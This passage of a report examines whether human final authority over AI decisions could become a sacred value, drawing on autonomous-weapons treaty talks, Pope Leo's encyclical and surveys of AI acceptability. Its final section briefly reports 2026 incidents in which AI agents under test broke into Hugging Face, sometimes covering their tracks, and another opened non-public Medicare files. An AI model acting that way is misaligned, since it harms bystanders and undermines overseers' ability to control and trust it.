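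The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has taken a more limited position. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down missiles could therefore remain legal. The ICRC is mainly concerned with the people a weapon might kill, so it does not insist on a human decision for every shot. According to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and Guterres jointly described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line" in August 2026.

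Moral language has an unusual role in this area of law. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people not covered by a specific treaty are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that if the public finds autonomous killing intolerable, the weapons may already conflict with the law. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has, but it gave the campaign a reason to commission opinion polls.

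Being able to point to votes also helped. Stop Killer Robots describes the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons as the first the UN had adopted. The General Assembly passed it with 152 votes in favour. A second resolution a year later received 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Only three states opposed it and 15 abstained.

These majorities probably overstate how firmly governments hold the view. The 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussing the weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), so a government could vote for it and go on developing them. In 1945 Lauterpacht made a similar complaint about declarations of human rights. The votes have also shifted from year to year. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted 161 to 3 in November 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states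 vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 to 5 in November 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The United States had voted for the earlier resolutions but opposed the 2025 one. In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

### The treaty talks

A treaty would require governments to give something up. The 128 members of the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used this rule to prevent negotiations. In 2023 the members could agree only that a group of experts should draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would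 be binding.

The draft slowly gained supporters. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from it, and by September 2026 more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on a text that same month. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

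The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference. Guterres asked them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

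The Swiss diplomat who presided called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). His organization now wants to move the issue to another forum, according to Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Opponents of landmines moved to another forum in the 1990s, after the same convention had failed to ban the weapons. They got a treaty within about a year and a half, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

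In JURIST's account of the conference, countries disagreed over whether the law needed changing, but neither the United States nor Russia defended letting machines choose human targets. Governments evidently find this hard to defend in public, much as American officials after 2001 found it hard to defend torture. But torture was already illegal, whereas no treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune notes that some countries already use them. Many governments say that machines must not decide to kill people, but they have not yet set up the prohibitions and penalties that would give the rule a collective sacred status.

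### What *Magnifica Humanitas* argues

The Catholic Church has taken part in the Geneva talks since they began in 2014. In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Francis died the following April, and his successor, Leo XIV, kept the position and gave it more authority. Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter that teaches Catholic doctrine, is called *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that set out the Church's response to industrial capitalism.

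The Vatican had already warned about autonomous weapons in its 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*, but that text came from Vatican departments. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the new encyclical, says that an encyclical carries "the full magisterial weight of social teaching". Catholic bishops and teachers would find it much harder to treat an encyclical as one opinion among several.

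Leo starts from the general principle that human intelligence should always guide technology (paragraph 97). In paragraph 198 he applies this to war, saying it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His reason is that moral judgement involves conscience and responsibility. An artificial system might identify an enemy fighter more reliably than a tired soldier, but on this view it still can't judge whether killing the fighter is right, and it can't answer for the killing.

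This argument depends on machines having no conscience, not on their performing badly. It differs in this from Beccaria's main argument against torture, which depended on torture being a bad way to find the truth. Leo has no doubt that machines lack a conscience, and told governments in October that "machines are tools, not persons", according to Constantin (2026), in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. Someone who thought that a future AI system might have a conscience could accept his reasoning and still reject his conclusion. They would also have to explain how such a system could be responsible for a death, since it is unclear what punishing it would mean.

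The words "or otherwise irreversible" extend the prohibition beyond weapons, but how far is unclear. An execution is irreversible, and so is withdrawing life support from a patient who then dies. A prison sentence is a harder case, because a higher court can release the prisoner but nobody can give back the years already served. If that loss makes a sentence irreversible, the encyclical forbids courts to let a sentencing system make the final decision; otherwise, it may only advise against it.

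Paragraphs 199 and 200 follow the prohibition with criteria and with requirements that Leo treats as non-negotiable. People talk about sacred values this way. Leo is probably not using this language as a bargaining ploy, because the Vatican has no arsenal to bargain with, but for the same reason it gives up nothing by insisting on the rule. If a Catholic country refused an autonomous weapon that its army wanted, that would be a stronger sign that the value is sacred.

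### Where the teaching stops

The encyclical does not treat every decision in this way. Paragraph 102 discusses systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Leo calls delegating such decisions a risk but doesn't forbid it. He must have known about the possible harm, since at the launch he warned about algorithms that may deny people healthcare, employment or security, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). But a person wrongly refused a loan can complain and the bank can correct its mistake, whereas a killing can't be reversed.

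Catholics reserve worship for God, and paragraph 113 warns against making any single human faculty absolute. This rules out one way of making human final authority sacred, which is to revere human intelligence as such and conclude that a person's decision is better than a machine's just because a person made it. Leo's argument does not support that view. It holds that people must keep the decision to kill because they have a conscience and will have to answer for what they do, which are burdens as much as privileges.

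Historically, the idea of human dignity has mainly concerned people whom others might wrong, but this teaching also concerns the person who decides to kill. It protects the potential victim by requiring someone with a conscience to take responsibility for the killing. A soldier who approved a computer's list of targets without reading it would technically comply with the rule, but he would not have made the moral judgement that the rule is supposed to preserve.

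Leo seems aware of this problem. On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the Geneva conference, he wrote that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as Silverman reports. "Freedom" would plainly cover prison sentences. But "oversight" is a weaker word than "decision", because a person can oversee a system that makes most of the choices. For a court, this might mean a judge who has time to read each case and can overrule the system, but not necessarily one who works out every sentence from the beginning.

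### Churches as carriers

A pope can spread a moral claim through channels that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lacks. The campaign is a coalition of more than 250 organizations, according to Human Rights Watch, but it depends on donors and journalists' attention. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, runs schools and universities on every inhabited continent, and has an annual calendar of observances. These include the World Day of Peace on 1 January, and Francis devoted his 2024 message for that day to AI, including autonomous weapons. If Sheikh and colleagues are right that communities make preferences sacred by including them in religious ritual, especially under threat, such occasions matter more than speeches to diplomats.

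Catholics do not always agree with papal teaching. In 2018 Francis changed the official summary of Catholic teaching to say that the death penalty is inadmissible, but many American Catholics still support capital punishment. That teaching also concerns a deliberate decision to kill someone, so the response to it may be a fair guide to how people with other reasons to disagree will receive an encyclical on weapons.

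At the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, said that the document was about the human person in an age of technological power, not simply "on" AI, according to The Catholic Herald. *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, on missionsocieties.ca, reports that Leo said he had listened to scientists, engineers, political leaders and families, and had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons. A co-founder of the AI company Anthropic helped present the text at the Vatican.

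The reception in Washington was likely to be cooler. Leo had already clashed with the White House over the war with Iran. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that the encyclical also calls "just war" theory outdated, and that the Trump administration had recently used that theory. Christians have used it since Augustine to distinguish permissible wars from impermissible ones, so some Catholics may also find the encyclical's position hard to accept. They could disagree with Leo about just war and still think that a human must decide whom to kill. But if Americans come to see that requirement as part of a quarrel between the pope and the president, some of the president's supporters may reject it along with Leo's view of just war.

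Other religious bodies have taken up the claim, in stronger and weaker forms. In 2014 the Dutch peace organization PAX and Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement, collected religious leaders' signatures for a declaration that called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organization, also campaigns against autonomous weapons. In *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international law*, it described the first UN resolution on them as the result of campaigners' hard work.

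The public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, reached a different balance in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019). The statement says that nobody can delegate moral culpability in war to AI, and that lethal action involving AI needs human oversight or review. But it accepts that AI in war may save lives, and it judges military uses by the principles of just war. A Southern Baptist and a Catholic could therefore agree that a human must remain responsible but disagree about how much a machine may do.

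### What the polls found

The campaign's polls, conducted by the research company Ipsos, suggest that most people agree with it. Ipsos explained to respondents how autonomous weapons differ from drones that people control, then asked how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war.

| Ipsos poll | Countries | Opposed | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% |
| 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% |
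| 2020–21 | 28 | 61% | 21% |

In the last of these polls, majorities opposed the weapons in the United States (55%), Russia (58%) and China (53%), so their governments are developing them despite majority opposition. American opinion seems to have changed little since 2013, when a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, also found 55% opposed, though its question was worded differently.

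Ipsos gave opponents of autonomous weapons a list of possible concerns. In both 2018 and 2020–21, 66% of them, or about 40% of everyone polled, agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. A little over half of the opponents chose the concern that the weapons would be unaccountable. These answers suggest a moral conviction, not just a fear of malfunction. But people chose them from a list, and the question had already mentioned that the UN was reviewing the weapons' moral implications. In the research on GM food, reports of disgust depended heavily on which answers people could choose.

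The polls also did not mention any benefit. Respondents who agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill did not say whether they would make an exception, so the 40% cannot be compared with the shares of people who called GM food or Iran's nuclear programme unacceptable no matter how great the benefits.

### When the weapons have advantages

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz pointed out that earlier surveys had asked about autonomous weapons without describing a military situation or an alternative. He ran two survey experiments to see how Americans would respond when there was something to gain, describing different circumstances to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing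 to use them when this would protect American forces.

Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that campaigners should be careful about claiming that the public conscience is on their side. His results seriously challenge the idea that most Americans hold the human decision to kill sacred, but are less of a challenge to the idea that some do. Average support can rise a great deal because people with weak views change their minds, even while a minority continues to refuse.

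The benefit he described was also the protection of soldiers, not an ordinary material gain. Weighing lives against the principle that a human should decide is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. People who would accept autonomous weapons to save an American platoon might be outraged by a general who wanted them because they were cheaper. Horowitz did not test this, and neither Ipsos nor Carpenter offered people money or savings.

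In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) examined three reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: that they would cause accidents, that nobody would be clearly responsible for the results, and that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person. The concern about accidents mattered most clearly, as attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

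Heyns and Leo rank the reasons in nearly the opposite order. For them, even a perfectly accurate machine should not decide to kill. Many Americans seem to care more about whether the weapon hits the wrong person, and they could change their minds if engineers showed that it did so less often than soldiers. Two-thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos polls had agreed that a moral line was at stake, but agreeing with a principle is easier than keeping to it when that would mean more civilian deaths.

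People who are confident that a weapon will hit the right target may care less about who chose the target, much as participants in Skitka and Houston's experiment cared little about a trial once they were sure the defendant was guilty.

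## Moral opposition to AI in surveys and headlines

Campaigners objected to autonomous weapons before most armies had them, whereas moral opposition to ordinary AI has grown alongside products that many people already use for writing letters, making pictures or companionship. Most of the research is about the use of AI, not about who should have final authority over decisions.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, including Yoel Inbar, who also worked on the 2013 survey of GM food. The paper had two studies when it appeared in 2025 and now has four. The researchers analysed news headlines, surveyed Americans about several uses of AI, and later observed whether some of the same people would use AI when it benefited them.

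### AI in the headlines

The headlines came from a large collection of American media texts. According to a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The moralization of artificial intelligence*), the researchers analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. They found that AI was about as moralized as GM organisms and vaccines, and the summary ranks it above both. Headlines used more moral language after companies released major AI products such as the image generator DALL-E. The sharpest rise came within weeks of the chatbot ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

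The headlines show how quickly journalists reacted, but readers may have been slower. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and a moral word in a headline about AI may condemn a company or a cheating student rather than the technology. The comparison with GM food and vaccines also depends on the years chosen. The fiercest arguments over GM food were over by 2018, so matching GM food was not very hard. Matching vaccines is more impressive, because those years include the Covid-19 pandemic.

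### A minority with firm views

In three surveys of representative samples of Americans, the share of participants who opposed a use of AI ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. The uses included art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

Most opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with sacred values and moral convictions. They said they would still oppose the use of AI even if it proved beneficial (consequence insensitivity), objected to a little of it about as much as to a lot (quantity insensitivity), and thought it wrong everywhere (universalism).

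Most opponents of a use of AI can still be a minority of the population. If 60% of opponents were absolute, they would make up about a quarter of the population for a use that 44% of people opposed, and under 4% for a use that 6% opposed. In the 2013 survey of GM food, 46% of all participants were absolute opponents.

As with GM food, some people may choose the absolute answer because they don't believe in the benefits. Quantity insensitivity is harder to explain this way. Someone who objects to AI only because it does harm should think a thousand uses much worse than one.

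When Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people to explain their views, those who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons. The researchers conclude that resistance to AI is partly moral and that practical arguments alone may not overcome it. But we would also expect practical reasons from people who are actually worried about practical matters, as most absolute opponents of GM food seemed to be.

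### One attitude or several?

The researchers also tested whether people have separate moral views about each use of AI. They used structural equation models, which describe statistically how unobserved attitudes could produce the pattern of survey answers. In one kind of model, a person's answers about art come from one attitude and their answers about legal tools from another. In a simpler model, a single attitude to AI influences all the answers. The simpler model fitted best, so a person who moralizes AI art is also likely to moralize AI companions, although the two uses have little in common.

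An early version of the paper took this as support for the idea that people's moral attitudes to AI shape their later reasoning about its effects. The current abstract describes only a "generalized moral sentiment". That caution is justified, because answers given at one time cannot show which attitude came first. A single factor might also reflect distrust of technology companies, wariness of new technology in general, or a habit of choosing extreme answers.

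If there really is one general attitude toward AI, many people who say that an AI system should never decide a court case may be expressing a general dislike of AI rather than a specific belief in human final authority. They might object just as much to a painting made by AI.

### Refusing a useful tool

The fourth study tested whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The researchers invited people from two of the surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less.

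This is better evidence than most research on sacred values provides, since few studies offer participants a real benefit and watch them turn it down. The 573-day gap also suggests that the attitude is fairly stable. But people who moralize AI may have avoided it for years before the first survey, and might have turned it down only because they were less used to it. Refusing AI for one task was also a smaller sacrifice than giving up meat at every meal.

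Grading involves judgement, so some participants may have avoided AI because they think a person should judge another person's work. Others may have avoided it because they think using AI is wrong. The 42% figure doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

### The legal question

Of the four uses of AI in the first version of the paper, legal AI is most similar to the judge's veto. Law, art and companionship were the three uses for which most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. It therefore seems that at least some Americans would object to AI in the law even if it performed better.

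"Legal AI" can mean a tool that lawyers use to search old cases or draft contracts, or a system that a court lets pass sentence. People who oppose all of these uses would not be reassured by a judge's veto, because they don't want the system used at all. Others might accept the research tool and object only when nobody can overrule the machine. This report is concerned with the second group, but a question about legal AI in general cannot distinguish it from the first.

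### A hundred uses of AI

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 specific ways to use or treat AI. The sample matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read descriptions of 12 of these ways. For each one, they first ticked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

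The table shows some of the uses that hand a decision or a serious responsibility to AI. About 70 people rated each one, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What AI does | Acceptability (1–7) | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides about launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 64% |
| Determines criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
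| Performs surgery with no human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 49% |
| Controls air traffic without human oversight | 2.20 | 85% | 68% |
| Decides asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Judges small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Makes hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
| Grades student work without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 67% |
| Determines eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
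| Issues traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |

All ten fall below the neutral score of 4, and AI sentencing is close to the bottom of the whole list. As the decisions become less serious, people see less risk and object less, while their view of accountability hardly changes. They think AI grading reduces accountability at least as much as AI sentencing does, but find it much more acceptable. The low scores therefore may not show strong support for human final authority. People do accept one use, customer service, without any human involvement.

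Uses of AI that don't involve making decisions also received low scores. A romantic relationship with an AI robot takes no authority away from anybody, but it scored 1.89, almost the same as criminal sentencing, and 97% of respondents called it unnatural.

### What makes a use unacceptable

The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the differences in average acceptability among the 100 uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. Some of this accuracy could come from people who disliked a use and then ticked every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also averaged the perceptions of people who found each use acceptable with those of people who did not, weighting the two groups equally. The qualities then still predicted 46.6% of the differences.

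For the 40 uses by organizations, their published results give this equation:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

R is the share of people, from 0 to 1, who called the use risky. B, D, U and A are the shares who called it beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and bad for accountability. For criminal sentencing, R, B, D, U and A were 0.91, 0.20, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.62, and the equation gives 1.83, compared with the actual 1.85.

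We can use the equation to roughly estimate what would happen if AI sentencing improved. If nobody thought it risky any more, its predicted score would rise from 1.83 to 3.32, which is still on the unacceptable side. If everyone also agreed that it was beneficial, the score would be 4.16, just above neutral. Removing only concern about accountability would raise the score to 2.44.

This is a rough guide at best. The equation describes differences between uses, and views of a single use might not follow the same line as people change their minds. The effect of benefit was also not statistically significant for organizations. Still, it suggests that the objection to AI sentencing is not only about mistakes and, for the average person, is not absolute.

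Acceptability ratings do not measure moral conviction. Someone could give a pilotless passenger plane the lowest score just because they expect it to crash. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone would keep that score regardless of the benefits.

### Machines and moral decisions

People disliked machines making moral decisions before ChatGPT existed. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred that machines not make moral decisions in any of these areas, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced this aversion partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. They also tried to reduce it, for example by limiting the machine to advising a human. Some attempts helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

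An objection to AI that depends on beliefs about machines may weaken as those beliefs change. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and Ladak (2024), one in five American adults already believed that some AI systems were sentient. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine will also be more moral. If the public shares this assumption, more capable systems may seem better qualified to judge people, whether or not they are.

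Later work also finds that people prefer humans when the machine does equally well. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI advisers that gave identical advice.

People object less to AI when it only checks whether someone has followed the rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 participants considered AI either checking moral compliance or making moral decisions. The average preference for AI over a human was 46.9 in the compliance group and 34.5 in the decision group. In the decision group, 52% said that moral situations need humans because these situations are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% in the compliance group. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared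 with 18% in the decision group.

A court could use this distinction by having a system warn a judge when a sentence is harsher than the guidelines allow. The system would be checking compliance, and the judge would still decide. But many people in each group held views far from the average, with standard deviations of 38.4 and 34.9.

### When AI does the job better

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested whether better performance removes the objection. They asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants first judged whether AI should take over each job given its abilities at the time, then imagined AI that did the job better than a human and at lower cost.

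The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second, so most of the resistance was about performance. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) attributes resistance to doubts about feasibility rather than ethical objections to devaluing human labour. That explanation does not fit every job, because people still rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when the AI was better and cheaper. Friis and Riley also built a scale of moral repugnance, which measures whether people think a use of AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and found that these occupations scored high on it.

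*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports a total of 23,570 ratings in its abstract, or about 25 for each occupation. That is enough to describe the labour market as a whole, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one job.

The jobs that stayed off-limits mostly involve a personal relationship. This fits a review of 163 studies, described in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, which found that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need personal treatment. When a task feels personal, they may reject AI even if it outperforms humans. A defendant probably sees a criminal sentence as personal and wants the court to consider his circumstances. A traffic fine is usually the same for everyone, which may be partly why people mind automatic tickets less.

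People are much more willing to accept AI when it doesn't replace the human worker. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 94–96% support for AI as a tool that assists human workers. This is hard to reconcile with widespread absolute opposition to using AI. It is what we would expect if people mainly want a human to remain responsible, but also if they just want people to keep their jobs. A worker who uses AI also may not make the final decision, since an employer can require them to follow the AI's recommendations.

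Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI considered its uses more acceptable (r = 0.22). They suggest a feedback loop in which people try the uses they already accept and then accept them more. This could weaken objections to AI in minor decisions first, as people get used to automatic fines and benefit claims. However, the correlation may also arise because people who dislike AI avoid it.

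Art is an exception, because the more people learn about how AI art systems work, the less morally acceptable they find them, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. When Christie's held an auction of AI art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the systems on copyrighted work without consent. Using these systems more would not answer that complaint. Artists have spread the moral claim effectively, but it concerns theft and would be no weaker if a human made every decision.

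### Concern is not conviction

Many more people worry about AI than object to it absolutely. In 2023, Anthis and Ladak found that 63% of American adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI. A September 2025 Pew survey, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, found that Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI and that most wanted more control over how it is used.

It would be a mistake to count these people as moral opponents, because people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it morally wrong. A person might want to ban very intelligent AI because they expect to lose their job or their life, and might drop the demand if engineers found a way to make it safe. That is a prudent response to danger, whereas a moral conviction would remain at least partly in place after the danger had gone.

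Concern can turn into moral conviction through moral piggybacking, as it did with second-hand smoke. Pollsters who ask only about concern cannot tell whether this has happened with AI. They would also need to ask Skitka's questions about moral conviction and whether any benefit would change people's minds.

### Is absolute opposition reasonable?

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the moralization study, thinks that moral opposition to AI stops people from thinking clearly. In the description of his June 2026 Heterodox Academy talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he says that it makes people ignore evidence, give up benefits and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict." Oldemburgo de Mello raised a related concern that month in an essay for Inzlicht's newsletter, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). She argues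 that good policy needs people who ask hard questions about AI, and she fears that those who care most are leaving the discussion.

Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that Oldemburgo de Mello's studies had not compared critics with companies, and that it may be harder to make companies put responsibility before profit. Another thought that people use moral language because nobody listened when they raised their concerns in other ways. Oldemburgo de Mello replied that she did not want critics to stop moralizing AI. She wanted them to take part and get their facts right, since companies can easily dismiss inaccurate criticism. Inzlicht went further and said that people should moralize as little as possible and, when they do, should let evidence change their moral views.

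In August she took up the harder question of whether a person can reasonably oppose AI regardless of its consequences. Inzlicht writes in his introduction to her second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), that she accepts that such a position could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and moralization. He adds that the people who hold it are a vocal minority.

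Inzlicht's criticism works well against someone who says that AI is useless, learns that it isn't, and immediately finds another objection. It works less well against someone who accepts all the evidence and still objects. Such an objection need not come from ignoring the evidence, any more than a parent's refusal to sell a child does. Whether a court may let a sentencing system decide without a judge, for example, is only partly an empirical question, since people can agree on how often the system misjudges defendants and still disagree about who must answer for the sentence.

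A researcher could tell these two kinds of opponent apart by asking what they believe about the system's accuracy and whether any benefit would change their minds, then showing them evidence about its accuracy and asking both questions again. Someone who holds a principle should be able to revise their belief about accuracy without changing their answer about benefits, whereas someone protecting a conclusion would probably resist the evidence too.

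### Using AI or losing the last word?

So far, the people who have most clearly moralized AI object to using it. They oppose AI art and companions as well as AI legal tools, and many of them avoid AI even for tasks where it would help them. This opposition has developed in the few years since ChatGPT appeared, and journalists and artists are among those spreading it.

Support for keeping humans in charge is broader but less firm. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of Americans said that AI should remain subservient to humans, even if it were sentient. Participants in their own study rated it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) to shut down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. These answers favour human authority, but participants gave up nothing by giving them, and a person can find it acceptable to switch a machine off without thinking it wrong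 to let one decide.

People also don't seem to apply a general rule that a human must make the final decision. They accept automatic customer service but strongly reject automatic sentencing. The uses they reject most include many that could kill or permanently harm someone, which is close to where Leo draws the line in *Magnifica Humanitas*. A scale in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) includes the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and researchers could adapt it for courts, hospitals and welfare offices.

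Without such questions, it is unclear whether Americans hold a moral conviction about the judge's veto or just prefer to have one.

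## What the cases imply for human authority over AI

People who today only prefer a human veto over AI could come to hold it as a moral conviction or a sacred value. The eight cases differ widely in how such changes began, who spread them and how long they lasted.

| Case | Trigger | Carriers | Timescale | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette smoking | Evidence that smoke harms bystanders | Health officials, doctors, charities, local governments | About a decade for the moral change | More than three decades, without a ban on sales |
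| Eating meat | Videos and lectures about animal suffering | Campaigners and individual vegetarians | Weeks for some individuals | No growth in vegetarianism in about 40 years |
| GM food | Unfamiliar crops during the beef crisis | Environmental groups, newspapers, supermarkets | About two years in Europe | Almost 30 years as an opinion, though many opponents eat it |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Foreign pressure after the discovery of 2002 | The state, its broadcasters and Friday sermons | About eight years | Still government policy after two bombing campaigns; public support uncertain |
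| The human person | Horror at violence | Reformers, churches, lawyers, activists | Decades or centuries | Strict laws, but governments break them and many people would make exceptions |
| French cults and the US Constitution | Revolution in France; no single moment in the US | French politicians; American officials, courts and schools | Months for the cults; generations for the Constitution | The cults vanished; reverence for the Constitution lasts but often yields to party |
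| Autonomous weapons | The prospect of machines choosing targets | Campaigners, the UN, the Red Cross, churches | 14 years so far | No treaty yet; support for the weapons rises when they protect soldiers |
| Moral opposition to AI | New products, above all ChatGPT | Journalists and artists | Weeks in headlines; about four years so far | Earlier attitudes predicted refusal to use AI up to 573 days later |

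How fast a change happened did not determine how long it lasted. Europeans turned against GM food in about two years and still oppose it, while the French cults spread even faster and disappeared. Most of the lasting changes had an institution that repeated the claim every year, whether or not anyone felt strongly about it at the time. American schools, for example, teach the Constitution each September.

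The changes also differed in how much people had to give up. Most Americans could condemn smoking without giving anything up, but few could do the same with meat. Keeping final authority with humans would require little sacrifice at first, since courts already employ judges, but the sacrifice would grow with every improvement in the systems that judges can overrule.

Most of the cases concern something people should stop doing, and a person can obey a rule against smoking by doing nothing. Human final authority is more like Congress's authority over war than like clean air, because people keep it only by using it. A judge who stops reading the files can lose it without breaking any rule.

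Eight cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. Moral campaigns that failed early leave few records, so the table probably makes lasting moral change look more common than it is.

### The incidents of 2026 as triggers

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents, and they sometimes tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). In September the Australian government revealed that another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June.

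These incidents resemble second-hand smoke most clearly in harming bystanders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, just as office workers had not agreed to breathe a colleague's smoke. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them."

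Neither incident had victims whom people could easily picture. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four Hugging Face accounts and that researchers thought the attack was noisy and stoppable. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent in Australia breached a statistics website and opened both public and non-public files.

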